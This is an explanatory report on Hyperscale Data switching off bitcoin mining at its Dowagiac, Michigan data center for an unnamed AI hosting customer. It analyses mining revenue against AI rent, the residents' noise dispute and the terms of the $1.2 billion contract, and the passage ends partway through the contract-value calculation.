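# Hyperscale Data's switch from bitcoin mining to AI hosting in Michigan

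## What happened at the Michigan site in September 2026?

Hyperscale Data, Inc. is a small American company that owns a data center in Dowagiac, in southwestern Michigan. Its shares trade on the NYSE American exchange under the symbol GPUS. The data center mainly mined bitcoin until the end of August 2026. On 1 September, the company switched off every mining machine there to prepare the building for a customer that wants to run artificial intelligence (AI) computers in it. Hyperscale Data (2026) announced the shutdown the next day and said the customer could bring in more than $1.2 billion in revenue if it uses both of its options to extend and stays for twenty years. The company did not name the customer.

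Bitcoin mining keeps the digital currency's ledger of payments running. Specialized machines around the world compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to the ledger and collects newly issued bitcoin plus fees. A correct guess takes an enormous number of tries, so electricity is a miner's main running cost, and the industry describes a mining site by the power it draws. That power is measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. An average American home draws a little over a thousand watts across the year, so 20 MW would supply about 16,000 homes.

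Data center operators use the same unit, but a megawatt in an AI contract usually refers to critical IT capacity, the power available to the computers, not counting cooling and electrical losses. The building has to draw more than that from the grid. Hyperscale Data estimates that 52 MW of critical IT capacity, the most this customer could take under the deal, would use no more than about 20% of the 340 MW the company hopes eventually to have in Dowagiac. That is 68 MW, or roughly 1.3 MW from the grid at most for each megawatt at the computers. At that ratio, the 20 MW the customer has signed for would need up to 26 MW in a building that has about 30 MW, so the miners and the new tenant could not both have run there at full size.

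The arrangement between them is colocation, or hosting, in which the owner of a data center rents out space, power and cooling, and the customer installs its own computers. Hyperscale Data's customer is a neocloud, a company that specializes in renting computing power to others for AI.

### The company and the building

Under its earlier name, Ault Alliance, Hyperscale Data was a holding company whose investments included oil exploration, crane services, defense, hotels and textiles, according to a 2025 account in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. In 2024 it announced that it would change its name, focus entirely on AI and data centers, and part with its other businesses. In September 2026 it still held a mix of other businesses through a subsidiary called Ault Capital Group, including hotels, equipment rental and a lending company, and expected to separate from them in 2027.

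The Dowagiac building is a former factory that dates from 1972. It has 617,000 square feet of space on a 34.5-acre lot at 415 East Prairie Ronde Street. The company, then named BitNile, bought it in May 2022. Residents suing over noise say operations began in March 2022, according to ClassAction.org's summary of their complaint, *Michigan Data Center Faces Class Action Lawsuit*. By either date, the site had been running for more than four years when the miners were switched off. The subsidiary that operates the site, Alliance Cloud Services, LLC, is the defendant in that lawsuit and signed the AI contract.

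The company had long talked about replacing the miners. In 2024 it announced that it would shift its mining to Montana and expand the Michigan building for AI, according to States Newsroom's *Federal class-action lawsuit filed over Dowagiac data center noise* (2026). In January 2025 it signed a three-year agreement with a Silicon Valley cloud company for seven racks of computers at about 40 kilowatts each, or about 0.28 MW in total. The 2026 contract is about seventy times larger, so the earlier deal is little evidence of whether the company can run an AI site of the size it has now promised.

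The company's plans for more electricity also predate the new 20 MW contract, which is meant to use power the building already has. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025 that the company had an agreement in principle with the local utility to go from about 30 MW to 300 MW. The work was to take 44 months from a formal authorization, which the two sides were still negotiating. The September announcement now gives the figure as 340 MW, and the company warns that the added capacity may never become available.

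### From the June contract to the September shutdown

In May 2026 Hyperscale Data told investors that prospective customers were strongly interested in the site and that it expected one or more agreements within weeks or months. On 15 June it announced that it was in talks. Its subsidiary Alliance Cloud Services signed a master services agreement on 23 June, and Hyperscale Data announced it on 24 June.

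The customer gets 20 MW of critical IT capacity for an initial term of ten years, according to Hyperscale Data's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the notice that a listed company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event. Alliance is to deliver the capacity in two 10 MW halves, with target dates of 21 September and the end of 2026.

At that point the company expected to move power from the miners to the customer in steps, and thought it might keep some machines mining during the transition. A delivery in two halves would have suited this plan, since the company could have kept mining bitcoin through the autumn with the power meant for the second half.

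In mid-July, Hyperscale Data's chief executive, William Horne, faced about 300 residents at a Dowagiac city council meeting and told reporters afterwards that mining would shut down completely within three months. Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale CEO breaks silence at contentious Dowagiac city council meeting* (2026) also reports that Horne said AI computing and a business building and training humanoid robots would replace it. He thought the change could create about 500 jobs, but would not say whether they would last or promise any of them to people in Dowagiac.

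The shutdown came after about seven weeks. According to Hyperscale Data's 2 September account, the customer inspected the building, the company made progress on engineering design and equipment purchases, and the two then agreed to end mining immediately to speed up preparation. Horne added that the shutdown let staff focus the site's power and resources on preparing for the customer. The company also expects a gain from selling the mining machines.

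That explanation is plausible, but the company gave no date for the inspection and did not describe what the customer found or asked for. There is no public account from the customer either. The decision looks less sudden than "immediately" suggests, because under the June timetable the first 10 MW was due on 21 September and the miners using that power would have had to stop by then anyway. The company departed from the June plan by also stopping the miners that used the rest of the power. The customer was not due to receive its second 10 MW until the end of the year, so the company gave up whatever those machines might have earned in the meantime.

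Noise may also have played a part, although the company did not mention it in the September announcement. The mining hall had an open wall that let in outside air to cool the machines, and Horne confirmed in July that the cooling system was the main source of the noise neighbors complained about, according to ABC57's *Hyperscale CEO hears residents concerns over expanding Dowagiac Data Center*. The city, which limits noise to 65 decibels by day and 55 at night, had issued notices of violation that the company was contesting. Residents within a mile of the site also had a federal class-action suit pending, announced in late May. On 10 August the council approved $10,000 for a sound engineer to help build the city's case, according to Watershed Voice's *Dowagiac council approves $10K for sound study at data center* (2026).

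All of this gave the company a reason to shut the miners off early, but it does not show that noise decided the date. Horne had also disputed how much of the noise the company caused. He said engineers hired by the company had measured the noise with the mining equipment temporarily off and found levels still close to the city's limits, which would mean that some of the sound came from elsewhere.

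Ami File, who lives near the building, says in ABC57's *Bitcoin mining ceases at Dowagiac data center, consistent humming no longer heard* that the machines had been going off and on for two or three weeks before they fell silent. "I can hear the birds now too, it's insane," she told the local television station. Her account fits the company's date and suggests that the miners were already running irregularly in the second half of August. Horne has said that the company will close up the open wall, but he could not say how loud the AI computers, which also need cooling, will be.

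### What stopped and what continued

The news in early September 2026 was the shutdown of bitcoin mining at the Michigan site. Hyperscale Data's headline also mentioned its $1.2 billion contract, which could have made the deal seem new to anyone who read only the headlines, but the deal was ten weeks old. The June filing had already included the 20 MW figure, the ten-year term, the extension options and the revenue estimate.

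The company stopped mining at Dowagiac but kept the building. Over the summer, it had bought 48.5 neighboring acres, which Horne described as a buffer between the data center and nearby homes.

Hyperscale Data is less certain to remain the owner. On 11 August, three weeks before the shutdown, it announced that its board was reviewing options for the site, including selling or leasing all or part of it, bringing in a partner, and continuing as before. On 14 September, Hyperscale Data (2026) set a minimum sale price of $750 million and said management believed the site could be worth $1.25 billion or more. Both figures are the seller's own, and the minimum price does not show that anyone has offered that much. By 28 October, the company had engaged Newmark, a commercial real estate firm, to arrange long-term debt for the data center (Hyperscale Data, 2026). Borrowing against the building suggests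 that the company intends to keep it, but does not rule out a sale.

Hyperscale Data continued about 10 MW of bitcoin mining at its Montana site, according to The Block's *Hyperscale Data shares hit all-time low as company flips Michigan site* (2026). The Dowagiac building has about 30 MW of power, so the company probably shut down most of its mining. In June it had also talked about exploring another 125 MW in Montana. But it has not fully carried out its 2024 plan to move mining from Michigan to Montana, since it intends to sell the Michigan machines.

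Nothing published up to the end of October appears to identify the customer. Hyperscale Data's June filing refers only to "a customer" and states that the company has no other material relationship with it. The copy of the contract that the company filed has parts blacked out. In September the company described the customer only as a "California-based neocloud provider". The Block does not name it, and neither does Oladimeji (2026), in *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center*.

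Hyperscale Data has announced business with several unnamed Californian companies, so the Dowagiac tenant is easy to confuse with the others. One of those is the cloud company that took the seven racks in January 2025. Another is an AI company with which Hyperscale Data said in July 2026 it was highly confident of signing an agreement. Unlike the Dowagiac lease, that agreement would have Hyperscale Data supply the computing itself and so act as the neocloud. Hyperscale Data has not said whether any of these customers are connected. While the Dowagiac tenant remains unnamed, outsiders cannot look up its accounts or its other leases, and they have no independent way to judge whether it can pay rent on 20 MW for ten years.

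## Why would a bitcoin miner switch off working machines for an AI tenant?

The main reason to switch is that the AI tenant would pay more than three times as much per megawatt-hour (one megawatt of power for one hour) as bitcoin mining brought in at the start of September 2026, according to the company's own figures. Some of the extra revenue will go toward costs that a miner doesn't have, and mining has advantages that revenue per megawatt-hour doesn't measure.

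### How a miner earns money

A miner's chance of winning the next block, or batch of transactions, equals its share of the network's guesses. The network produces about 144 blocks a day, and each one pays the winner 3.125 new bitcoin plus fees. Fees made up only 0.70% of this income in August 2026 (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026, *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series — August 2026*), so nearly all mining income comes from the roughly 450 new bitcoin a day that all miners share.

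Miners express their income as hashprice, the amount earned per day for one petahash per second of computing power. A hash is one guess, and a petahash is a quadrillion of them. Hashprice rises with the price of bitcoin and falls when competitors add machines, because more machines then share roughly the same number of coins. The network's software keeps blocks coming at about the same pace by adjusting the difficulty of the guessing about every two weeks.

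Both effects were strong in 2026. In June, when Hyperscale Data signed its contract, hashprice fell to $27.74, then a record daily low, and averaged $30.37 for the month, according to *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series — June 2026*. Many miners switched off, and on 14 June the difficulty dropped by about 10%, which helped those still running. The computing power that left in the two weeks before that drop was about half of what the whole network had four years earlier, according to TheEnergyMag's industry newsletter *Miner Weekly* (2026).

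Bitcoin rose by about a quarter in August, from $62,889 to $78,312, with most of the gain in two days. Hashprice rose from $31.63 to $39.33, its biggest monthly rise since November 2024. Hyperscale Data switched off its Michigan miners the next day. The recovery was temporary. Miners turned machines back on, and by late October the network's computing power was about 13% above its July level, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). Bitcoin then fell to about $58,600 by 30 November, and CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) put hashprice that day at about $25.70, below June's record low.

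Over a longer period, miners also face the halving, which cuts the number of new coins per block in half roughly every four years. The last halving was in April 2024, and the next should come in 2028. On that schedule, the ten-year initial term of the AI contract would span three halvings, and by its end a block would bring about 0.39 new bitcoin. To earn the same revenue from the same machines, a miner would need the bitcoin price to rise eightfold, most of its competitors to leave, or some of both.

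Bitcoin's price has risen after each halving so far and then fallen steeply, most recently from a peak of $126,000 in October 2025 to $60,000, according to Schwab Asset Management's *Bitcoin Mining Economics and the Pivot to AI* (2026). There have been only four halvings, which is not much to base a ten-year plan on.

### What a megawatt-hour earned in Dowagiac

Mining machines also differ in how much electricity they use per guess, which the industry measures in joules per terahash. A terahash is a thousandth of a petahash. Machines that together make one petahash per second at *e* joules per terahash draw *e* kilowatts, so in a day they use 0.024 × *e* megawatt-hours. If hashprice is *H* dollars, then:

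**Revenue per megawatt-hour = H / (0.024 × e)**

Hyperscale Data had been replacing its older S19J Pro machines with S21+ machines, according to its *All Bitcoin to Be Retained in Corporate Treasury*. Bitmain, which makes both, rates the S21+ at about 16.5 joules per terahash and the S19J Pro at about 30. Hashprice averaged $39.60 per petahash per day in the first week of September, according to Harper and colleagues. At that price, an S21+ would have earned 39.60 / (0.024 × 16.5), or $100 per megawatt-hour, and an S19J Pro $55.

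| Period in 2026 | Hashprice | S21+, per MWh | S19J Pro, per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| June average | $30.37 | $77 | $42 |
| First week of September | $39.60 | $100 | $55 |
| 30 November | $25.70 | $65 | $36 |

These results are close to published estimates. For 31 August, the day before the shutdown, *Hashrate Index Roundup (August 31, 2026)* (Farahani, 2026) gives $99 for machines in the S21+'s efficiency class and $51 for those in the S19J Pro's.

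Miners pay for electricity out of that revenue. Harper and colleagues put the average cost across the network at about $48 per megawatt-hour. At that price, an S21+ had about $52 per megawatt-hour left in early September, and an S19J Pro had about $7, before staff, repairs and the cost of the machine. The S19J Pro, the older model, would have lost money on electricity alone in June and at the end of November. Older machines had done much better a year earlier, in September 2025, when their class earned about $68 per megawatt-hour, according to Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2025). Hyperscale Data's own electricity price may be higher or lower than the average.

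It is unclear how many of each model were running in Dowagiac at the end, but the company's mining revenue is a clue. It was about $21 million in 2025, down from $25 million in 2024, according to figures that edgar.tools compiled from the company's filings. If about 30 MW in Michigan and 10 MW in Montana had run all year, $21 million would be about $60 per megawatt-hour. At 2025's average hashprice of $50.68, an S21+ would have earned about $128 per megawatt-hour and an S19J Pro about $70. So either older machines did most of the mining that year, or much of the fleet stood idle for part of it. The $100 figure for September 2026 is probably too high for the site as a whole, unless the company replaced most of its old machines in the first eight months of 2026.

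### How the rent compares

Hyperscale Data's twenty-year revenue estimate works out to about $3 million per megawatt per year. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about $342 per megawatt-hour, compared with $100 at best for mining.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The customer pays for power at the computers, but the building may draw up to 1.3 times as much from the grid. The rent could be as low as $263 when measured at the grid. The Dowagiac miners used outside air for cooling and needed little extra power.

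How much the company keeps also depends on who pays for electricity. If the fee has to cover electricity at $48 per megawatt-hour, the company would spend up to $62 for each megawatt-hour the computers use and keep about $280. If the tenant pays for electricity separately, the company keeps the full $342. Both amounts are several times the $52 left over from running an S21+ in early September.

A bigger uncertainty is whether $342 is a realistic rent. The September issue of TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* estimated what six comparable companies earned from AI hosting in the second quarter of 2026. The estimates ranged from $86 to $300 per megawatt-hour, with a median of about $175, all below Hyperscale Data's figure. That figure is closer to the roughly $322 the newsletter estimates CoreWeave, a large neocloud, was paying for its data centers, but CoreWeave's number includes costs on top of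 the landlord's rent.

Hyperscale Data's fee may likewise cover more than space and cooling, or its revenue estimate may be too high. At $175, the customer's 20 MW would bring in about $31 million a year instead of $60 million. At early September prices, mining with the 26 MW of grid power the customer may need would have brought in about $23 million a year if every machine was an S21+, and less than $13 million if every one was an S19J Pro. The switch would still raise revenue, but by much less than the company's headline suggests.

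A neocloud can afford such rents because AI computing sells for more than the space that houses it. TheEnergyMag estimates that companies renting out AI computing earned about $800 to $1,200 per megawatt-hour. That revenue has to pay for the chips, the network and the software. Bitdeer earned the most per megawatt-hour, but its AI cloud business reported costs higher than its revenue. In Dowagiac, the customer would carry the risk that its chips become outdated or stand idle. This would affect Hyperscale Data only if the customer could no longer pay.

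Revenue per megawatt-hour also leaves out the cost of converting the building. A miner that already owns working machines can keep running them without spending much more, while an AI landlord has to invest heavily before collecting any rent. The six hosting companies in TheEnergyMag's comparison invested nearly 15 times as much in the quarter as they took in.

### The income given up since September

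Since 1 September the site has had neither miners nor a paying AI tenant. In early November the company was aiming to power up the first 10 MW in December, according to Basis Desk's *Hyperscale Data Holds $50.6M in Bitcoin and Cash* (2026). Even if the company meets that target, the site will have gone at least three months without income from mining or AI hosting.

Outsiders can only estimate the income Hyperscale Data lost by switching off its miners. If all 30 MW had kept mining from 1 September to the end of December, the machines would have used about 88,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, costing about $4.2 million at the industry average. In early September, traders on Luxor's forward market, where miners can sell future output at a fixed price, expected hashprice to average $36.98 through February. At that price, the site would have earned about $8.2 million if every machine was an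 S21+, or $4.5 million if every machine was an S19J Pro. After paying for electricity, the company would have made between about $0.3 million and $4 million.

The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range. The 2025 accounts suggest the fleet was old or partly idle, and the machines may already have been running irregularly in late August. Hashprice was also far below $36.98 by the end of November, so a miner that had not fixed its price in advance would have earned less.

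If the company's rent estimate is right, 20 MW would bring in about $5 million a month, so stopping the miners early would pay for itself if it made the customer's full capacity available about a month sooner. It is hard to tell whether it has sped up the work, because the target for the first 10 MW has moved from 21 September to December. A delay in the AI work costs much more than the lost mining. A month without rent on the first 10 MW alone costs about $2.5 million, more than the whole building could have earned from mining in a month at early September prices, even before electricity costs.

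### What mining still has in its favor

A bitcoin miner can plug in machines and sell the coins on an open market the same day, so it doesn't have to find a customer or risk an empty building if a single tenant fails. By contrast, Hyperscale Data's whole plan for Dowagiac depends on one unnamed customer.

Miners can also switch off for an hour when electricity is expensive, whereas AI customers generally expect power around the clock. In Texas, large users can reduce their transmission charges for the year by using less power at a few moments of peak demand each summer, and miners there regularly pause to do so. That saving does not apply in Michigan, but being able to pause is useful wherever power prices vary over the day.

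Newer machines would also have narrowed the gap. TheEnergyMag estimated in early September that Bitmain's latest water-cooled model, the S23 Hyd., earned about $179 per megawatt-hour, slightly more than the median AI landlord. A miner with money to invest could have bought such machines instead of converting its building. But the landlord has a multiyear contract and may be able to pass on its electricity costs, while the miner's revenue changes daily. By the end of November, the same machine would have earned only about $113 per megawatt-hour.

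Hyperscale Data used to argue for mining bitcoin and running AI computers at the same site. When it announced the S21+ upgrade, it said this combination put it in a good position among American data center operators, and it planned to keep all the bitcoin it mined. It has since closed the Michigan mine, and in November it announced the sale of its remaining coins to reduce debt and pay for the AI conversion, as Hyperscale Data (2026) reported. The company has therefore given up most of what it would gain from a recovery in bitcoin's price, though its Montana mine would still benefit.

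### Other miners and the market for used machines

Many larger miners have made the same choice. Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (April 2026) reported that the big mining companies were on course to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year, and that falling coin prices and rising energy costs had sped up the change. TheEnergyMag found that the listed miners it follows cut their computing power by about 15% in the first half of 2026, compared with 10% for the whole network. The listed miners' AI revenue rose by 52% between the first and second quarters.

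VanEck, an American investment manager, argued in March 2026 that the stock market undervalued miners' sites. A site with a working grid connection can be worth more to an AI company than to a miner. However, VanEck sells funds that invest in miners, so it has a financial interest in the argument. For a small company, a site's value also depends on whether the company can raise the money to convert it, which a grid connection does not guarantee.

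The switch has also left miners with equipment they no longer need. IREN, a former bitcoin miner that now sells AI computing, recorded a $450.4 million write-down during its transition. A write-down uses no cash when it is recorded, but it means the company no longer expects to recover the assets' full value on its books. Publicly traded miners removed about $1.5 billion worth of equipment in the first half of 2026, by one estimate. If much of it reaches the second-hand market, sellers such as Hyperscale Data will have to accept lower prices.

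Hyperscale Data said in September that it expected a gain from selling its Michigan machines (30 MW would power roughly 7,700 to 10,000 of them, depending on the mix of models). A gain only means that the machines sell for more than their value on the company's books after depreciation. For old machines that value can be very low, so the company could report a gain and still raise little cash. Mining machines are also worth less when hashprice falls, and hashprice fell by about a third between early September and the end of November. The company does not appear to have announced a completed sale.

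## What does the contract oblige each side to do?

Hyperscale Data's subsidiary, Alliance Cloud Services, has to fit out part of the Dowagiac building, supply 20 MW of critical IT capacity there and serve the customer for ten years. The customer has to pay a monthly fee for the capacity, and it put down $10.6 million at the start. Hyperscale Data summarized these duties in its SEC filing of 24 June 2026 (accession number 0001214659-26-007704). The summary leaves out terms that strongly affect the contract's value, including the price per kilowatt.

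Hyperscale Data attached the contract to the filing as Exhibit 10.1, but blacked out some passages and left out the annexes, the schedules and some of the contract's own exhibits. Colocation contracts often put prices, technical specifications and service standards in the schedules. SEC rules let a company black out terms that it treats as confidential, unless they are material, meaning important to an investor's decision. The company has promised the SEC an unredacted copy on request, but has not promised investors one.

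### The space and the two phases

The customer gets an exclusive license to use a defined part of the building, the "service area". A license is permission to use a space, whereas a lease normally gives the tenant a legal interest in the property. Licenses are common in this business. For example, H5 Data Centers' *Master Services Agreement* (2024) with its customer The Cloud Minders uses the word "licensor" for the data center provider.

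Whether the contract is a lease or a license could matter if Hyperscale Data sells the site, which its board is considering. A lease usually binds a new owner automatically, while a license often does not. However, a court may treat an exclusive license as a lease if it works like one. A buyer who wanted the AI revenue would probably take over the contract either way.

The exclusive right covers only the service area, and the summary includes no duty to stop mining in the rest of the building. Hyperscale Data linked the shutdown to "the requirements" of the contract in the headline of its September announcement. But the two sides agreed on the shutdown only after the customer's inspection, so they seem to have decided during the summer to end mining early.

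Alliance has to build, equip and commission the capacity in two phases of 10 MW, each in its own portion of the service area. Commissioning means testing the power and cooling equipment before the customer relies on it. Phase 1 was due on 21 September 2026, 90 days after the signing on 23 June, and Phase 2 is due on 20 December, 180 days after the signing. Hyperscale Data describes both dates as targets, so missing one is not necessarily a breach of contract. The summary gives no later date by which Alliance must deliver.

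### When the ten years start to run

The license for each phase starts on the day Alliance hands over the space and its electrical capacity. Both phases end together, on the last day of the month in which the tenth "contract year" finishes.

The first contract year can last longer than twelve months. It starts on delivery and ends a year after the delivery of Phase 1 or a year after 23 December 2026, whichever is later. The other nine contract years last twelve months each. Three possible delivery dates show how this works:

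| Phase 1 delivered | First contract year ends | Initial term ends |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2026 (target) | 22 December 2027 | 31 December 2036 |
| 15 December 2026 | 22 December 2027 | 31 December 2036 |
| 1 April 2027 | 31 March 2028 | 31 March 2037 |

Delivery on the target date would have brought Alliance about ten years and three months of fees from Phase 1. In early November, the company was aiming for delivery around mid-December. Delivery then does not move the end date, so Alliance cannot make up the lost weeks later. Based on the company's own average of $60 million a year for the full 20 MW, the 85 lost days of Phase 1 fees would have been worth about $7 million.

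If Alliance delivers Phase 1 after 23 December, the contract also ends later, so Alliance still gets ten years of fees from that phase. The delivery date of Phase 2 doesn't affect when the contract ends, so a delay there reduces the fees Alliance collects. If Alliance delivered Phase 1 in mid-December 2026 and Phase 2 on 1 July 2027, the customer would pay for the second 10 MW for nine and a half years, and Alliance would collect about $16 million less than if it had delivered Phase 2 on time. This is based on the definitions in the summary, and the full contract may adjust for such delays.

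### What the customer pays

The monthly fee depends on how many kilowatts Alliance delivers, so Alliance earns no monthly fee for a phase until it delivers that phase. This also suggests the customer pays for the capacity available to it, even if it is slow to install its computers or leaves some idle. The customer has to prepay part of the fee, but Hyperscale Data does not give the amount.

The summary also does not give the price. The revenue estimate averages $250 per kilowatt per month over twenty years, but the first-year fee could be quite different. The summary refers to recurring charges "for each Contract Year", which would allow the fee to rise over time. Parties usually negotiate such increases, known as escalators. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026) advises the parties to a colocation agreement to consider them, either at a fixed rate or tied to an index.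 In a data hall license that Los Angeles County proposed to take, the base fee rises by 3% a year from July 2027.

The customer also had to pay $5 million on the day of signing and owes one-time payments toward the fit-out of both phases. It is unclear whether the $5 million is one of these payments or is in addition to them.

Alliance can keep the $5 million unless it fails to substantially complete the remaining fit-out work as the contract requires and the customer then uses its right to terminate. "Substantially complete" is a construction term for work that is ready to use apart from minor items. If Alliance finishes late but the customer stays, Alliance keeps the money. It also appears to keep the money if the customer leaves for a different reason, such as poor service after the computers are running.

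Alliance holds the remaining $5.6 million as a cash security deposit in case the customer fails to pay. On 29 June, six days after the signing, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that the customer had already provided the whole $10.6 million. This is the best public evidence that the unnamed customer is serious, but the sum is a small part of what the project needs. In the same release, the company said it wanted to set aside about $120 million to develop the site.

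### How much protection the deposit gives

The company's revenue estimate of $1.2 billion over twenty years comes to about $164,000 a day. The deposit would replace that revenue for about a month:

**$5.6 million / ($1.2 billion / 20 years / 365 days) ≈ 34 days**

If the fee starts lower and rises each year, the deposit covers somewhat more time at first. With 3% annual increases and the same twenty-year total, revenue in the first full year would be about $45 million, and the deposit would cover about 46 days of it.

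The deposit also falls by a third of its original amount on each of the first three anniversaries of the target date for Phase 2, as long as the customer is not in default. That leaves about $3.7 million after 20 December 2027, $1.9 million a year later and nothing after 20 December 2029, when the initial term still has seven years to run. The reductions follow the target date even if Alliance delivers Phase 2 late. If Phase 2 opened a year late, the customer would get a third of its deposit back just as it started paying for the second 10 MW.

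Letting a deposit shrink can make sense because Alliance takes its biggest risk at the start, when it spends money on a building that suits this customer. Once the customer has filled the service area with AI computers, which cost far more than $5.6 million, it has a strong reason to keep paying for the space. That reason weakens as the computers age and disappears if the customer runs out of money. By then the deposit would be gone or nearly gone, and Alliance would have to find a new tenant or try to collect from an insolvent one.

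### Who pays for electricity

In the filing, Hyperscale Data does not say whether the monthly fee includes electricity. This makes a large difference to Alliance's profit, because a year's electricity for the customer's 20 MW could cost about $11 million at the average price that bitcoin miners pay.

Colocation contracts differ in how they charge for electricity. Morgan Lewis lists power among the charges that a monthly fee may include. Los Angeles County would pay $2,520 a year for each of 870 kilowatts and pay separately for electricity, at an estimated 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the county used all 870 kilowatts around the clock, electricity would add about $1.1 million a year to a base fee of $2.2 million.

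The customer bears the risk of rising electricity prices if power is billed separately. If Alliance has promised a fixed fee that includes power, Alliance bears that risk for ten years and would pay part of the headline revenue to the utility.

### Late delivery and poor service

The only remedy for late delivery that Hyperscale Data describes is the customer's right to terminate over unfinished fit-out work. The company does not disclose how long the customer has to wait before terminating, or whether the customer would also get its prepaid fees back or receive damages. The contract has "penalty" provisions, but the company does not explain what triggers them, which could be late delivery, service interruptions or failures by the customer.

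If the contract rules out damages for late delivery and the customer does not terminate, a delay would cost Alliance only the fees it could not yet charge.

Even without damages, a right to terminate gives the customer bargaining power. A customer that badly needs computing space will probably wait for a late building. But one that has found cheaper space elsewhere, or no longer needs 20 MW, may use the delay to end its ten-year commitment or negotiate a lower fee.

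Once the computers are running, the customer's main remedy is likely to be service credits, which are deductions from its bill when the provider misses an agreed standard. The usual standard is the share of time that power is available. A promise of 99.9% allows nearly nine hours of interruption a year, while 99.99% allows about 53 minutes. Morgan Lewis notes that the right level depends on the customer's business, its equipment and the design of the space.

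The June summary confirms that the contract includes service credits, but gives neither the service standard that triggers them nor the size of the deductions. It also mentions a limitation of liability, which normally caps what one side can claim from the other. Without knowing the cap, outsiders cannot estimate what a serious failure would cost Alliance.

### Extending, leaving early and guarantees

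Only the customer can use the two five-year extension options. Alliance cannot make the customer stay beyond the initial term, and it presumably cannot refuse an extension as long as the customer has kept to the contract.

This arrangement favors the customer if the contract fixes the price of the extensions in advance. Suppose the fee is $250 per kilowatt per month in 2036. If similar space then costs $150 elsewhere, the customer can move out or ask for a discount. If it costs $350, the customer can extend and keep paying $250. Extending at market prices would remove most of that advantage, but the company's twenty-year revenue estimate would then depend on a guess about prices in the 2030s and 2040s.

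The filing does not make clear which of these applies. Hyperscale Data defines contract years as ending with the initial term, so the yearly charges it mentions may cover only the first ten years. But the company gave a figure for all twenty years, so it either has an agreed price for the extensions or assumed one. The company also does not say how much notice the customer must give. Notice matters to Alliance because finding a replacement for a 20 MW tenant could take a long time, and the building might need more work to suit the new tenant.

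The company lists termination among the contract's "customary" provisions but, apart from the fit-out right, does not explain when either side can end the contract early. If the customer could leave after a few years for a modest fee, the ten-year term would give Alliance much less security than it appears to. Alliance would be much better protected if the customer had to pay the remaining fees on leaving and could afford to do so.

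Each side's protection depends partly on whether anyone has guaranteed the other side's obligations. Alliance, which Hyperscale Data owns, signed the contract. A parent company is not normally responsible for the debts of a limited liability company it owns, so if Alliance failed to perform, the customer could usually claim only against Alliance. A guarantee from Hyperscale Data would let the customer claim against the parent too. Similarly, a guarantee from a wealthy parent or business partner of the customer could be worth far more to Alliance than the deposit.

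The June summary mentions no guarantee for either side. The omission is weak evidence that the customer has no well-known guarantor, since one would have been a selling point with investors. But the company is keeping the customer's identity confidential, and naming a guarantor might reveal it.

### Is the further 32 MW an option?

Hyperscale Data has described the customer's claim on another 32 MW in two ways. In the June filing, the company called it a right of first offer that applies "if available", but in its September announcement, it referred to the customer's "options for the additional power".

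An option would let the customer demand the capacity on agreed terms, and Alliance would have to supply it. A right of first offer normally means only that Alliance must approach this customer before it offers the capacity to anyone else. If the utility brought another 100 MW to the site in 2030, a customer with an open option could claim 32 MW of it, and Alliance would have to keep that much free until the customer decided. Under a right of first offer, Alliance would propose terms to the customer and could look for another tenant if the customer declined. If Alliance never put the power on the market, it would not have to offer the customer any.

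The words "if available" matter because the site does not have the power today. The customer's first 20 MW may use most of the building's supply, and based on the company's estimate of grid use, another 32 MW for the computers would need up to 42 MW more. Under the terms in the filing, Alliance has not promised that this power will exist, whereas a firm option might put it in breach if it could not supply it.

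The company's estimate of $3 billion in total revenue assumes that the customer takes the extra capacity within two years. In the June filing, those two years run from the signing, so they end on 23 June 2028. In its later announcements, the company counts from the start of the initial term, which would move the date to about December 2028 if Phase 1 opened in mid-December 2026.

Data Center Dynamics' *Hyperscale Data to scale Michigan data center to 300MW* gives a 44-month schedule for the larger grid connection, which fits neither date. Even if the company and the utility had signed the formal authorization on the same day as the AI contract, the work would have lasted until February 2030. To finish by June 2028, they would have had to sign in October 2024, before the company had announced even an agreement in principle. Unless the customer commits to the capacity by 2028 and waits for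 it, or part of the power arrives early, the $3 billion estimate depends on capacity that the site is unlikely to have in time.

The distinction also affects what Alliance can offer to others. On 15 July, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it expected to sign an agreement with a Californian AI company for the same campus. If the June customer held an option, Alliance would have to hold back 32 MW of any new supply before promising power to anyone else. A right of first offer might only require Alliance to ask the June customer first. It might not even require that, because Hyperscale Data planned in July to sell computing services, and the right may apply only when Alliance offers space and power to an outside tenant.

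The customer's right to the extra 32 MW may be closer to an option than to an ordinary right of first offer. The extra capacity would add about $1.8 billion to the company's estimate, or $56 million per megawatt, compared with $60 million per megawatt for the first 20 MW. The rates are similar, so the contract may already set a price for the additional capacity, although the company could simply have assumed that the customer would pay about the same again. An agreed price would strengthen the customer's right, but it would not oblige Alliance to obtain the power.

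Where the filing's description of the contract conflicts with the June press release, the filing's is more reliable because it appears in a section that carries specific legal liability for misleading statements. The company attached the press release to the same filing under a heading that exempts the release from that liability, although general rules against misleading investors still apply to it.

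## How much of the $1.2 billion depends on the two extensions?

Half of the $1.2 billion depends on the extensions if the customer pays the same fee every year, and more than half does if the fee rises over time. The customer has committed to ten years, but Hyperscale Data's estimate covers twenty.

Hyperscale Data has not always made clear that the estimate assumes both extensions. It said so in its June filing, again on 29 June, and in the text of its September announcement. But on 15 July, it called the deal a "10-year master services agreement" valued at approximately $1.2 billion. Taken literally, that would mean the customer had agreed to pay $120 million a year, twice what the estimate implies. In September, The Block wrote of $1.2 billion over a "20-year term", as if the customer had committed to all twenty years.

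In the June filing, Hyperscale Data also made the figure "subject to the Provider meeting its obligations", the provider being Alliance. The company left out this second condition when it repeated the figure on 29 June, 15 July and 2 September.

### From the headline to a yearly fee

The $1.2 billion is a total contract value, meaning the revenue a contract would bring over a stated period, before costs and without discounting. The company's public figures give an average yearly fee:

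**$1.2 billion / 20 years = $60 million a year**

**$60 million / 20 MW = $3 million per MW per year**

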